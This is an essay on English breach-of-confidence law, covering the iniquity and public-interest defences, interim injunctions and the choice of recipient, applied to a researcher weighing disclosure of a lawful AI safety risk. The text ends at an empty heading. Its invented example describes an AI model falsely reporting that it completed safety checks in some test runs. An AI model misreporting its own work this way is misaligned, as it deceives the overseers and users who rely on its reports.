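# Public-interest and iniquity defences to breach of confidence, and the disclosure of lawful AI safety risks

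## Duties of confidence and the question of lawful AI risks

Breach of confidence is a civil wrong in English law and the legal systems that grew out of it. A person entrusted with information has a legal duty not to use or reveal it without permission, and whoever entrusted them with it can sue if they do. This duty of confidence can come from a contract or from the circumstances in which the information was shared. Doctors owe it to patients, employees owe it to employers, and two companies discussing a joint venture may well owe it to each other before they sign anything.

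Since *Gartside v Outram* in 1857, English judges have followed the iniquity rule, under which no duty of confidence protects information about crime, fraud or comparable wrongdoing. *Lion Laboratories v Evans*, in the 1980s, confirmed a broader public-interest defence, which can cover a danger that involves no wrongdoing.

The scope of that broader defence matters a great deal to people who work at AI companies. A safety researcher may well be alarmed by a lawful risk, meaning a serious danger to the public that involves no breach of law by the company keeping it secret. Whether the company could successfully sue her for revealing it depends partly on how the law protects the secret and on what a court can order against her.

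### One secret, three kinds of protection

The oldest protection comes from equity, the part of English law that judges built around good conscience, and it does not require an agreement. Its standard statement comes from a dispute between a moped designer named Coco and an engineering company, A.N. Clark. In April 1967 Coco began talks with the company about manufacturing his prototype, and over three months he gave the company drawings, technical information and a list of possible suppliers. The company drafted terms, but nobody signed them. In July it ended the talks, blaming his transmission for wearing out the rear tyre, and went on to sell its own moped, the Scamp, with a piston that Coco had designed.

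Coco had no contract to sue on. The judge who heard his application, Megarry (1969), in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, held that a claim without a contract normally needs three things:

1. The information must have "the necessary quality of confidence about it". Common knowledge does not qualify, however solemnly someone whispers it. A new idea built entirely from public materials can.
2. The owner must have passed it on "in circumstances importing an obligation of confidence". The test is whether any reasonable person in the recipient's shoes would have realised, on reasonable grounds, that the information came in confidence.
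3. The recipient must have used it without permission and to the detriment of the person who supplied it.

He left open whether a claimant must always show detriment to himself, since someone might have good reason to protect a secret that flatters him but would badly hurt a friend if revealed. He also doubted that equity would protect "trivial tittle-tattle". According to *Information Matters*, a briefing by the London law firm Farrer & Co, the House of Lords and the Supreme Court have both since endorsed the test, as have courts in Australia and Canada.

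The second protection is contract. A judge starts from the words of the agreement, which can cover more than equity does. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which may be a separate contract or a clause in a longer one, can cover "all non-public information", even if it is trivial, and the employer need not show that a reasonable person would have realised the information was given in confidence. Employees are not free to disclose confidential information just because their contract doesn't mention secrecy. The Law Commission's *Breach of Confidence* (1981), a report by the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a case in which a managing director's agreement contained no express promise of secrecy. The judge said that he would have read one in if he had needed to.

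The third protection is statute. Under *The Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*, which apply across the United Kingdom, disclosing a trade secret is unlawful where the disclosure is a breach of confidence. The full text published by the World Intellectual Property Organization defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps by its holder to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it. The definition does not cover all non-public information, since much of what a company wants to keep private has no commercial value of that sort. If a disclosure is not a breach of confidence, for example because the person making it has a defence, the regulations do not make it unlawful on that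 basis.

An employer can sue in contract, breach of confidence and trade secrets law over the same files. In *EMJ Plastics Limited v Mekina Industries Limited* (Campbell, 2026), a manager at a maker of moulded panels for bridges copied 11,579 documents onto a portable drive before he left. The company brought all three claims, then stopped pressing the trade secrets claim because it added nothing to the others. Campbell found that the manager had copied the files for use in a competing business. Much of the law of confidence developed around defendants like him, and its remedies reflect this.

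### What a court can order

A claimant who wins at trial can ask for a final injunction, which forbids further use or disclosure, and for damages for his loss or the profits the defendant made. He can also ask the court to order the return or destruction of anything that holds the information, even if the defendant made it. If an employee memorises a secret and later writes it down in her own notebook, for example, the employer can seek an order for the notebook. The Law Commission describes an Australian case in which a man stole cuttings of a special strain of nectarine, and the court ordered the destruction of every tree he had grown from them.

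Judges have discretion over injunctions, and between business rivals money is often an adequate remedy. Megarry suspected that in commerce the duty of confidence was really one of "not using without paying". He refused Coco a temporary injunction against the Scamp, partly because it would have left some 35 or 40 workers idle and partly because the written evidence left too much in doubt. Instead he accepted the company's offer to set aside five shillings for each engine until the trial.

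That solution does not work for someone who wants to warn the public, because a rival who pays a royalty can keep the secret, whereas a newspaper would publish it. Likewise, under the 2018 regulations, a court may let an alleged infringer go on using a trade secret in return for a financial guarantee, but may not let him disclose it on those terms. An injunction is therefore the most important order against a would-be discloser, particularly an interim injunction, which forbids disclosure until trial.

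For most interim injunctions, English courts follow *American Cyanamid v Ethicon*, a 1975 House of Lords ruling. The claimant has to show only that there is a serious question to try. The judge then considers whether money could compensate either side for its loss and, if not, which course would do less harm. When the factors balance, the judge will prefer to leave things as they are. In leak cases, this test tends to favour an injunction, because publication is irreversible and a delay can look harmless. The claimant must promise to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to have been wrong, but this may not help a person who wants to give a warning, because their loss may not be financial.

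The interim ruling then very often ends the dispute. Lord Denning, the most senior civil judge in the Court of Appeal, counted breach of confidence among the kinds of dispute in which "in 99 cases out of 100" the matter went no further than that ruling. The figure was rhetorical, but he could name three well-known confidence cases that had ended there. If the judge refuses the interim order, the secret is out within days and the employer has little left except a claim for damages. If the judge grants it, the employee faces a long and expensive wait, and her information may be stale by the time she can disclose it.

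The Human Rights Act 1998 made it harder to stop publication before trial. Section 12(3) forbids a court to do so unless it is satisfied that the claimant is "likely" to establish that publication should not be allowed. *Cream Holdings Ltd v Banerjee & Others (HL)*, a summary by the London barristers' chambers 5RB, describes the case in which the House of Lords settled the meaning of "likely". An in-house accountant copied her employer's documents without permission, and a newspaper publisher used them to support allegations of financial irregularities at the company. The company obtained an injunction against further stories. The Lords held that judges should be very slow to grant such an order unless the claimant will probably win at trial, and they lifted the injunction for what the accountant had already given to the *Liverpool Echo*.

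A weaker case can be enough where disclosure would have particularly grave consequences, or where the court needs a short order to give itself time to consider the application properly. An AI company would presumably rely on the first exception if the documents described how to make a system do something dangerous.

Courts still apply the higher bar. Arnold (2026), in *Bargain Busting Limited v Shenzhen SKE Technology Co Ltd*, applied it to a dispute between sellers of e-cigarettes, and the Court of Appeal set aside an interim injunction because the judge below had not found that the claimant would probably win. But the bar does not prevent delay. The first judge heard that case in spring 2025, and the trial is due in March 2027. In the accountant's case, based on the dates that ICLR, the publisher of the Law Reports, gives for the two appeals, twenty months passed between the Court of Appeal's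 ruling and the Lords' ruling on the preliminary question alone, and an AI company can release and replace a model in less time than that.

### No duty, or a duty with an excuse

A defendant who admits the disclosure can argue either that she never owed a duty of confidence about the information, or that she owed one but had good enough reason to break it. Koomen's *Breach of Confidence and the Public Interest Defence* traces the English cases from the first argument to the second. The iniquity rule was originally an argument of the first kind, holding that no confidence could arise about fraud. By the late 1960s, however, Lord Denning was referring to "just cause or excuse for breaking confidence", which assumes that there was a confidence to break.

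Whether the defendant never owed a duty of confidence or had an excuse for breaching it affects what the judge must consider. If no duty arose, then strictly it does not matter whom she told or whether she took money for it, and Koomen reads the original rule that way. If she needs an excuse, the judge will want to know who received the secret and how much she disclosed. An employee might therefore be excused for writing to a regulator but not for publishing the same facts. English judges have not always kept the two answers apart, and a signed contract makes them harder to separate, because it is awkward to tell someone who promised silence in writing that she never made a promise.

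Whether the defence prevents a duty from arising or excuses its breach also affects who has to prove what. The existence of a duty is part of the claimant's case, so a company that cannot establish one loses without the judge weighing any public interests. In practice, the employee must still bring some evidence that the secret concerned wrongdoing, since a bare accusation is unlikely to defeat a duty that otherwise looks sound. If the defence is an excuse, the company must prove the duty and the breach. On the traditional view, the employee must then show that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy, and she loses if the two are equal.

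The Law Commission found one important decision that went the other way. In 1975 the government tried to stop publication of a former minister's diaries of Cabinet meetings, and the judge required it to prove that the public interest called for a ban and that no stronger public interest weighed against one. The Commission could not say whether that approach applied beyond government secrets. When a private employer sues, it is safer to assume that the employee must prove the excuse at trial. Before trial, section 12(3) seems to shift part of that burden to the employer, because a company that must show it will probably win must also show that her public-interest defence will probably fail, if that defence has some substance.

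### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a safety researcher works at a company that is about to release a new AI model. In the logs of 400 internal test runs, she finds 12 in which the model reported that it had completed safety checks when it had not. A colleague could dismiss this 3 per cent rate as a glitch, but it could also mean a great many false reports once the model is widely used. The company complies with every rule that applies to it, so she has no breach of the law to report. Her contract forbids her to reveal any non-public information, which includes everything about the test runs.

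She is considering three courses:

- (a) telling a regulator what she found;
- (b) giving a journalist a summary of it;
- (c) posting the internal documents online, technical details included.

Each disclosure would break the wording of her contract. Under (a), the information goes to one public body, which might be able to act on it. Under (b), the public learns of the problem in as much detail as her summary contains and the journalist chooses to publish. Under (c), all the information is available to everyone, including the company's competitors and anyone who wants to know how to make a model skip its safety checks undetected.

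## Gartside v Outram: wrongdoing cannot be kept secret

In *Gartside v Outram*, a firm asked the Court of Chancery, which then administered equity, to forbid a former sales clerk from revealing what he had learned about its business. The clerk replied that the firm had been defrauding its customers. Some law reports date the decision to 1856 and others to 1857.

The judge, Vice-Chancellor Wood, held that an employer in that position had no right to the clerk's silence, because there was "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity". He first called this an exception to the duty of confidence but then corrected himself, since in his view no duty had ever arisen.

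Wood's reason was the public interest. If courts enforced secrecy of this kind, two people could make a binding bargain to hide a wrong, and anyone who learned of it in confidence could neither stop it nor help bring the offender to justice. He approved a line from counsel's argument in an eighteenth-century Irish case, that "no private obligations can dispense with" every member of society's duty to reveal unlawful plans to destroy the public welfare. Koomen reads this as requiring a breach of civil or criminal law that harms the public welfare.

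A lawful risk fails the legal half of that test, however much harm it threatens. But Wood's reasoning extends a little further than his rule. His point about bringing offenders to justice requires an offender. His point about stopping the evil would apply equally to someone who had learned in confidence that a lawful product was going to hurt people, although he was not asked about that situation.

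In 1919 the Court of Appeal narrowed the rule in *Weld-Blundell v Stephens*. A man had written his agent a letter that libelled several people. The agent's partner carelessly dropped it, and a stranger picked it up and passed on the contents. The people libelled sued the writer, who had to pay them £1,769. He then sued the agent for failing to keep the letter secret. Lord Justice Bankes thought the iniquity rule did not release the agent, even though libel is a civil wrong. The disclosure had served no useful purpose, and he suggested that the rule covered only a crime or civil wrong that somebody still proposed to commit. The House of Lords later held that the writer could not recover the money he had paid, but it decided this on causation, because the stranger had chosen to spread the letter.

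### From fraud to misconduct

The rule changed little for almost fifty years. Then a sales manager resigned from a laundry and towel-supply business and took confidential documents to a daily newspaper. He alleged that laundry firms had agreed to keep prices up and had not registered the agreement, although the Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1956 required them to. He also alleged that his employer had sent out a circular blaming its price increases on a new tax on employers, when the increases would bring it substantial extra profit.

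The employer sued and asked the court to strike out his public-interest defence before trial. In *Initial Services Ltd. v. Putterill and Another*, Denning, Salmon and Winn (1967) let the defence stand. Lord Denning rejected Bankes's limit and said the rule covered "crimes, frauds and misdeeds", whether already committed or only planned, provided the public interest justified the disclosure.

"Misdeeds" was a new term, and Lord Denning did not define it. The unregistered agreement fitted the old rule fairly well because it breached a statute. The circular apparently broke no law, but he still thought it "at least arguable" that the public ought to know if it was misleading. This part of the case helps someone who wants to disclose lawful conduct, but it gives weaker support than it appears to, because the court decided only that the defence deserved a trial. Lord Justice Salmon relied mainly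 on the statute. He did not think the law would help anyone who intended to keep breaching a duty that Parliament had imposed in the public interest. According to the case note *Initial Services Ltd v Putterill*, he added that the 1856 idea of iniquity might be too narrow or too wide for 1967.

Lord Denning also said that the information should go to someone with a proper interest in hearing it. A crime should be reported to the police and an unregistered price agreement to the registrar, though some misdeeds might justify going to the press. He left open what would happen if the employee had acted from spite or sold the story, and called it "a great evil" to trade in scandal for reward. Salmon was less willing to treat the choice of recipient as decisive. Such conditions are hard to reconcile with Wood's view that no confidence exists.

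Lord Denning went further the following year in *Fraser v Evans* (1968). Maurice Fraser was a public relations consultant whose firm worked for the military government of Greece. Someone in Athens leaked a translation of one of his reports, which reached *The Sunday Times*, and Fraser obtained an injunction before the article could appear. The Court of Appeal lifted it because the contract bound his firm to keep the Greek government's secrets but put the government under no such duty to him, so only the government could complain.

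That was enough to decide the case, but Lord Denning also considered the newspaper's other argument, that it had a good excuse for publishing. He treated iniquity as "merely an instance of just cause or excuse for breaking confidence" rather than as a principle. When he applied this to the facts, he doubted that *The Sunday Times* could show an excuse. His remark about iniquity, which later lawyers quote more than any other sentence in the case, therefore had no effect on the result.

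It still changed the question a judge had to ask, because "just cause or excuse" does not require a breach of law, or even a misdeed. The test also gives judges very little guidance. Koomen repeats a commentator's complaint that the phrase has a fine equitable ring but a meaning "as variable as the Chancellor's foot".

Two cases about the Church of Scientology show how variable the defence is. In *Hubbard v Vosper*, in 1971, the Court of Appeal refused to stop a book that described the Church's courses, and Lord Denning saw good ground for thinking that the courses contained "such dangerous material" that the public should know about it. In *Church of Scientology v Kaufman*, Mr Justice Goff refused an injunction against a man who said the courses had given him a nervous breakdown. One of his grounds was that the public interest required people to know what they were being asked to pay for.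 Koomen finds the result odd because, if the material harms those who read it, publication spreads the harm. She also suspects that the decisions were partly due to the judges' contempt for the Church, whose teaching Goff called "pernicious nonsense".

Her suspicion seems fair. Her objection about spreading harm is weaker, at least for a critical book, because nobody can warn people about a course without describing it. The objection has more force against the hypothetical researcher's third option, posting the internal documents online, because people could use the technical details as instructions.

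### Correcting a false image

The category was at its widest in 1977, in a dispute about pop stars. According to the case note *Woodward v Hutchins*, the defendant had been a press agent whose job was to get favourable coverage for a group of performers that included Tom Jones and Engelbert Humperdinck. After they parted amicably, he sold the *Daily Mirror* stories about their conduct, some involving drink and sex. The stars obtained an injunction, but the Court of Appeal discharged it in a judgment given on the spot.

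The court had an orthodox reason for doing so. The confidence claim was closely connected with a libel claim, the defendants said they would prove the stories true, and English judges do not normally grant an interim injunction against a libel that the defendant intends to prove true. Lord Denning added a much broader reason. He said that people who seek publicity for a flattering picture of themselves cannot complain when an employee corrects it, and that there should be "truth in publicity" just as there should be truth in advertising. He held that the public interest in knowing the truth outweighed the public interest in keeping the confidence. He was not troubled that the agent had taken a good deal of money, despite what he had said ten years earlier about scandal for reward.

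The decision in *Woodward* was widely criticised, and Koomen uses an example to explain why. Suppose a man lets people believe that he is healthy when he is ill. On a strict reading of Lord Denning's principle, his doctor could publish his medical records to correct that impression. Almost every secret worth keeping contradicts something that somebody believes, so an unqualified right not to be misled would leave very little of the duty of confidence. The Law Commission treated the case as one with special facts. It also insisted on distinguishing information that it is in the public interest to disclose from information that the public would merely enjoy, a distinction that *Woodward* blurs. Three decades after the decision, Browne's paper for a barristers' seminar, *Kiss & Tell Stories and Snatched Photographs* (2008), listed whether the case was "still good law" among five current practical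 issues in privacy claims against the press.

An employee of an AI company would do better to rely on the laundry's circular than on *Woodward*. She might still be drawn to *Woodward*, because a company that advertises a model that reports honestly on its own work has fostered an image, and the 12 false reports contradict it. But the circular misled customers about a price they were paying, whereas Tom Jones's false image did not lead anyone to buy anything dangerous.

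### Bad conduct that did not qualify

Meanwhile, other judges were trying to define the limits of the excuse. In 1972 Mr Justice Ungoed-Thomas heard a claim by Nora Beloff, a journalist on *The Observer*, against the satirical magazine *Private Eye*, which had printed a leaked confidential memorandum of hers. According to CIPIL, the intellectual property law centre at Cambridge, she sued for copyright infringement, although the judge thought breach of confidence would have been the better claim. She lost because she had written the memorandum as an employee, so the newspaper owned the copyright, and its editor had no authority to transfer it to her.

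The judge went on to consider whether the public interest would have excused *Private Eye*. His list of what the defence covers, which the case note *Beloff v Pressdram Ltd* quotes, comes to this:

- breaches of the country's security;
- breaches of law, including statutory duty;
- fraud;
- matters "otherwise destructive of the country or its people", including those "medically dangerous to the public";
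- "other misdeeds of similar gravity".

The memorandum, which identified one of Beloff's sources, revealed nothing of the sort. Someone disclosing a lawful risk would rely on the item about destruction and medical danger, because on its face it requires no breach of the law. But the final item refers to "other" misdeeds, which implies that everything before it is also a misdeed, and the judge said expressly that the public interest did not extend beyond serious misdeeds. The list does not settle whether a company commits a misdeed by lawfully selling something dangerous. The judge's remarks were also unnecessary to the result, because Beloff had already lost on ownership.

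Mr Justice Talbot soon had to apply the list in a case about thalidomide. Between 1958 and 1961 a subsidiary of the Distillers company sold drugs containing thalidomide in the United Kingdom, and doctors prescribed them as sedatives, particularly to pregnant women. The European Court of Human Rights, in *The Sunday Times v. The United Kingdom* (1979), put the number of children born with severe deformities at about 450. Users of the drug sued, and the court ordered Distillers to produce documents. An expert working for the users passed information from the documents to Times Newspapers, which knew how he had obtained it. Distillers asked for an interim injunction against publication, and Talbot granted it.

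He found no crime, fraud or misdeed. Negligence, "even if it could be proved", was not in the same class and could not create an exception to confidentiality. He treated Ungoed-Thomas's list as incomplete, so he also asked whether some competing public interest justified publication. He accepted that the public had an interest in the thalidomide story, but was not persuaded that this outweighed the interest in the proper administration of justice, which includes keeping confidential the documents that one side must hand over to the other in a lawsuit.

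The second half of that reasoning need not worry an employee much. A researcher who reads test logs at work has not obtained them under a court order, so the interest that tipped the balance for Distillers would be missing. The remark about negligence is a bigger obstacle. When an AI company breaks no specific rule, most of its safety failures, such as rushed tests or a warning that nobody followed up, would be negligence at worst. Koomen thinks Talbot had the wrong focus. She argues that if the defence weighs competing public interests, the nature of the information should matter more than the state of mind of the people who produced it, and that a real threat to public health from gross negligence is at least an arguable case for disclosure.

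The older cases also treat negligence awkwardly. Negligence that injures someone is a civil wrong, and Bankes had allowed disclosure of a proposed civil wrong. But people rarely plan to be negligent, so a rule about planned wrongs would not cover most negligence even without Talbot's exclusion.

The House of Lords gave the most authoritative refusal in *British Steel Corporation v Granada Television Ltd* (1980). Workers in the nationalised steel industry had been on strike since January 1980. Late that month somebody inside British Steel gave the makers of a Granada current affairs programme about 250 internal documents, many marked confidential or secret. Granada promised to protect the source and used 27 of the documents in a broadcast on 4 February. According to Bevan's *The Recent Decline and Fall of Freedom of the Press* (1983), the documents were evidence that the government, which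 had denied any part in the dispute, had told British Steel not to improve its pay offer, and that poor management was as much to blame for the strike as the steelworkers were.

British Steel sued for the return of the documents. Granada returned them with parts cut out to hide marks that could identify the source, and British Steel then asked the court to make Granada name him. The Lords ordered it to do so by four to one. Lord Wilberforce accepted that the iniquity rule covered misconduct generally, but held that it did not help Granada because the papers revealed at most mismanagement and government intervention. Viscount Dilhorne took the same view. Lord Fraser instead weighed the interests for and against publication, and favoured confidentiality because an organisation has to be able to run efficiently, without the suspicion that it employs disloyal staff.

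Lord Salmon dissented. He agreed that there had been no crime, fraud or misconduct at British Steel, but said that the papers contained even more important information. The corporation had lost £700 million in a year, which the nation had covered with an interest-free loan, and the documents described breakdowns, design faults and estimating errors of up to £200 million. He thought Granada had a moral duty to tell the people who were paying for all this. British Steel announced that it would not enforce the order before the source came forward in November. The source was a records officer whose job no longer existed.

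The ruling is weaker authority on this point than the court's rank suggests. Granada conceded from the start that British Steel could have obtained an injunction against the broadcast, and it never claimed a right to publish. The judges' comments on what counts as iniquity were therefore incidental, and the judges did not hear a full argument for the other side. Bevan calls the concession fatal and notes that Lord Fraser hinted strongly that Granada should have contested the point.

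### Misconduct or mismanagement?

The laundry and British Steel cases are hard to reconcile. The laundry blamed a tax for price rises that would increase its profits. British Steel blamed the unions for much of its trouble, though its own managers had helped to cause it. Both companies misled the public about where money was going, and neither statement plainly broke a law. Yet the laundry's circular was arguably a misdeed, while the steel papers showed only mismanagement.

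Koomen finds the decisions hard to reconcile and reports that Francis Gurry, who wrote a leading textbook on breach of confidence, could find only one distinction between them: the steel case did not involve deceit of the same kind. Gurry may be right. But if the rule depends on deceit, the distinction between misconduct and mismanagement does not itself decide whether the rule applies. The rule would cover a badly run company that lies about its mismanagement but not an equally badly run company that keeps quiet.

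Bevan's objection is more practical. The rule covers more than illegality but does not extend to mismanagement, and none of the Lords explained what lies in between. A journalist has to guess which side of the line documents fall on before any court has looked at them, and an employee would have to do the same with more to lose. Vagueness alone would not defeat the distinction, since courts already apply vague standards such as negligence.

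A harder problem is that the amount of harm hardly affects whether a disclosure meets the threshold. One about laundry prices did, and one about thalidomide did not. Whether that is absurd depends on the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to stop wrongdoers from using the courts to hide, as Salmon said in the laundry case, then the employer's conduct matters, and a careless drug company may have a better claim to the court's help than a dishonest laundry. If the purpose is to let people learn of dangers in time to do something about them, the employer's guilt is irrelevant. Wood gave both reasons in *Gartside* and did not have to choose between them, because disclosing a fraud on customers serves both purposes. In the later cases, the two reasons lead to different results.

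In the researcher's case of the 12 false reports, whether the rule applies depends heavily on what her managers knew and said, and she may have seen only part of that. If they never looked at the logs, they were careless, and Talbot would leave that outside the rule. If they read her analysis, thought 3 per cent acceptable and released the model, Lord Wilberforce might well call that mismanagement. If they also told customers that the model's reports on its own safety checks were reliable, she could point to the laundry's circular and argue that there was a misdeed. The model is equally dangerous in all three versions. A company that says nothing about safety in public would be better protected than one that makes a false promise, even if its model is worse.

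The line therefore works reasonably well as a test of whether an employer deserves the court's help, provided it centres on deceit, but it is a poor test of whether the public needs to know. The English Court of Appeal dropped the requirement of wrongdoing four years after the steel case, in *Lion Laboratories v Evans*, while some Australian judges have stayed much closer to Wood's original rule.

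## Lion Laboratories v Evans: danger without wrongdoing

In February 1979 Sir Robert Megarry, who had set out the test in *Coco* ten years earlier, decided a case about telephone tapping. A man on trial had learned that the authorities had intercepted his calls under a minister's warrant, and he sued to have this declared unlawful. According to the case note *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)*, Megarry dismissed the claim, though he thought the subject badly needed legislation.

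In the same judgment he thought a person could be excused for breaking a confidence even where there was "no misconduct or misdeed", and he gave the example of someone who learns in confidence of "an impending chemical or other disaster". If nobody is to blame for the danger and the authorities do not know about it, the public interest may require someone to tell them.

Megarry's example comes very close to describing a lawful risk. Koomen sees no sign that Megarry meant to limit the excuse to physical harm. The example is narrow in other ways, though, because the disaster is impending and the warning goes to the authorities rather than to a newspaper. It was also only a remark, since nobody in the case had tried to warn anyone. Five years later the Court of Appeal had to rule on the point.

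### The breath-testing machine

Lion Laboratories made the Lion Intoximeter 3000, which the police used to measure how much alcohol drivers had drunk. Prosecutors relied on its readings in court. By March 1984 the *Daily Express* had run critical reports on the machine, and on 14 March Douglas Hurd, a Home Office minister, defended it in Parliament. He told MPs that it checked its own calibration before and after each test and would not accept a sample if the first check failed (Hansard, 1984). A driver whose reading fell between the legal limit of 35 and 50 could also insist on a blood or urine test.

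Two former employees of Lion Laboratories took four internal memoranda without permission and went to the press with them. The memoranda indicated faults that could have led to the wrongful conviction of a significant number of motorists. On 8 March Lion sued the two of them and Express Newspapers for breach of confidence and copyright, and obtained an interim injunction. Mr Justice Leonard accepted that the public-interest defence did not depend on wrongdoing by Lion, but he still stopped publication.

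The defendants appealed, and the Court of Appeal discharged the injunction. ICLR's *Lion Laboratories Ltd. v. Evans and Others* (1984) dates the hearing to 19–26 March, so it ended less than three weeks after Lion started the case.

### Why Lion's innocence did not matter

Everyone agreed that the memoranda were confidential and that the defendants needed an excuse to publish them. Lord Justice Stephenson, who gave the leading judgment, saw a conflict between the public interest in keeping confidences and the public interest in learning about matters of real concern. He said that the press may have a right, and even a duty, to publish information that a source took unlawfully, whatever the source's motive. Lord Denning had left open what would happen to an employee who acted from spite, and Stephenson's words leave little of that doubt. He then set out four considerations:

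- Much of what interests the public is not something that the public interest requires anyone to publish.
- Newspapers and broadcasters gain from publishing what appeals to people, so they easily mistake their own interest for the public's.
- Sometimes an informer serves the public best by going to the police or another responsible body instead of the press.
- Lion's barrister conceded that by 1984 the iniquity rule covered "serious misdeeds or grave misconduct", but he argued that a defendant still had to show something of that kind, and nobody had alleged it against Lion.

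The precedents favoured the barrister's argument. The defendants' lawyers could not find a case in which the public interest had excused a disclosure when the claimant had done nothing wrong, and some of the Lords in the British Steel case had seemed content to speak of an "iniquity rule". Stephenson replied that the earlier cases involved wrongdoing but did not establish a rule requiring it. With the possible exception of *Beloff*, he found no authority that made misconduct essential. He adopted Lord Denning's remark in *Fraser v Evans* that iniquity is only one instance of just cause for breaking confidence, and made it part of the reason for the decision, which it had not been in *Fraser*.

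Stephenson tested Lion's argument with a hypothetical case in which Lion had warned the police that its machine was inaccurate, and the police had replied that they would go on using it anyway. On Lion's argument, the company could still silence its former employees because only the police would be at fault. Stephenson could not accept this. The public would have the same interest in hearing about the machine whoever was at fault, so the former employees ought to have the same right to break the confidence.

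The police in the example behave badly, so strictly it shows only that the wrongdoer need not be the person suing. It does not cover a danger for which nobody is to blame. But Stephenson's reason goes further, because a motorist who fails a faulty test faces the same conviction whether Lion, the police or nobody has done wrong. Stephenson also described the interest in the real case as one in disclosing a risk that people might be punished for offences they had not committed, and contrasted this with exposing offenders. The same contrast applies to Megarry's chemical disaster.

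Lord Justice Griffiths, quoted in the case note *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, thought the iniquity rule had grown up because the claimant had behaved disgracefully or criminally in most cases where the facts justified disclosure. On that view, judges had turned a usual feature of the defence into a condition of it. Griffiths could see "no sensible reason" to keep the condition. He still expected most successful defences to involve wrongdoing, and he described the exceptional disclosures as "vital in the public interest", so he was not inviting employees to publish whatever they thought important.

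*Lion Laboratories* therefore makes one of Wood's reasons in *Gartside*, the need to stop the evil, enough by itself.

### What the court did not decide

Before trial, the defendants only had to satisfy the judges that they had a serious public-interest defence that might succeed. The judges did not find that the machine was unreliable or that the defence would succeed. Stephenson said that there was no proof of a single wrongful conviction and that the court could not decide whether there had been any. It was enough that the question affected "the life, and even the liberty" of an unknown number of people. The appeal concerned only whether to stop publication, so it did not settle whether Lion could recover damages from the two people who took its papers.

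In 1984 a court would protect the secret unless the defendant showed a serious defence. Section 12(3) of the Human Rights Act has since moved that starting point in the defendant's favour.

Fifteen months after the ruling, the Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, published a report by government forensic scientists on the Lion machine and its rival, the Camic breath analyser. He told MPs that both machines were acceptable (Hansard, 1985). The scientists had found a fault in the Lion machine's acetone detector, but it occasionally made the machine underestimate the alcohol. The fault might therefore let a few guilty drivers escape prosecution, but it would not cause any driver below the limit to be prosecuted. In a small number of tests, the driver's two breath samples had also given very different results, and the government agreed that a blood or urine test should replace the breath test in such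 cases.

On the government's account, then, the injustice that the newspaper had warned about had not happened.

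## W v Edgell: who may be told

Although the Court of Appeal let the *Daily Express* print Lion's memoranda, English judges in the 1980s often allowed a person to give confidential information to an authority but not to a newspaper. They did so, or explained why they would, in disputes over a jockey's telephone calls, a spy's memoirs, an investment firm's affairs and a psychiatrist's report on a man who had killed five people. Each time the judges asked who could act on the information. They gave varying attention to whether anyone had first approached that person or body, and to how much the discloser revealed.

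### The jockey's telephone

Somebody tapped the home telephone of John Francome, then the champion jump jockey, and the *Daily Mirror* acquired the tapes. According to the case note *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers Ltd*, the newspaper said that these illegal recordings implicated him, and he faced possible disciplinary charges at the Jockey Club, which then governed British racing. He sued to stop publication, and the case reached the Court of Appeal in 1984.

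Koomen records that Sir John Donaldson, Lord Denning's successor as the court's senior civil judge, was willing to apply the public-interest defence to lawful conduct if it was "seriously contrary to the public interest". But he could not see, at least before a trial, what the public would gain from reading the tapes that it would not gain equally if the *Mirror* gave them to the police or the Jockey Club. He concluded that wider publication "could only serve the interests of the Daily Mirror". The court kept the contents out of the newspaper until the trial. Scott, in *Developments in the Law of Confidentiality*, points out that the order did not stop the *Mirror* from going to the police or the Jockey Club, since that would not have been a misuse of the information. Scott was himself the judge who first heard the three later disputes.

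Donaldson did not require the *Mirror* to show that it had tried the authorities. If one of them could deal with the matter, the newspaper had no justification for publishing anything on the tapes.

### Spycatcher

Peter Wright, a retired officer of the security service MI5, alleged in his memoir *Spycatcher*, among other things, that a former head of the service had been a Soviet spy and that a group of its officers had plotted against Harold Wilson's government. The book came out in the United States in July 1987, while the British government was still trying to keep its contents out of newspapers at home. In *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), decided in 1988, the House of Lords refused a permanent ban because the book was already available worldwide.

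In Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers (No 2), Lord Goff stated the principle that later judges rely on. The law protects confidences because keeping them is in the public interest, but that interest "may be outweighed by some other countervailing public interest which favours disclosure". Goff added that even when the balance favours disclosure, it need not favour disclosure to the media, and he gave alleged wrongdoing inside the security service as a classic example of a case for telling a limited audience. He also said that a bare allegation does not justify disclosure unless the recipient has made such inquiries as he reasonably can and is left with "a credible allegation from an apparently reliable source".

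Lord Griffiths, who had sat in *Lion Laboratories* four years earlier, explained why an authority is often the better recipient. The police or a regulator must use the information only for their inquiry, so it stays confidential if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, whereas a newspaper cannot take back what it has printed. He also confirmed that the defendant must prove the excuse when a private person or company sues, and that the reverse rule from the Cabinet diaries case applies when a government sues.

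Griffiths found it very hard to imagine facts that would justify a member of the security service in going public, but he allowed a theoretical exception. If an officer discovered an "iniquitous course of action" that clearly harmed the national interest, and could not persuade any senior colleague, any member of the establishment or the police to act, Griffiths would release him from his duty "so that he could alert his fellow citizens to the impending danger". The exception did not help Wright, whose accusations filled a few pages of a book mostly about MI5's organisation, methods and staff.

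When the case was in the Court of Appeal, Donaldson had said that such an officer should go first to the head of the service, then to the Home Secretary or the Prime Minister, and, if he suspected them too, to the Leader of the Opposition or a former Home Secretary. Donaldson accepted that newspapers could publish an allegation of serious wrongdoing if they had compelling evidence and had concluded that parliamentary control had broken down. Even then they could publish only the allegation, because the detailed evidence could show enemies how the service worked.

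Koomen finds some irony in this, since Wright could say he wrote the book because people in authority had not responded properly. They included the head of MI5, whom he suspected of spying. A rule that sends complainants to their superiors works badly when they distrust the people at the top, which is presumably why Donaldson's list went beyond the Prime Minister.

An employee of an AI company would probably not have to approach so many people, because Griffiths was describing officers who owe a lifelong duty of silence for the sake of national security. He was also stricter than his colleagues, and was the only one of the Lords who thought *The Observer* and *The Guardian* had broken the law with their first articles about the book. But his exception is narrower than the defence in *Lion Laboratories* in one respect, because the officer he imagined had discovered wrongdoing as well as danger.

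### Reporting to a regulator

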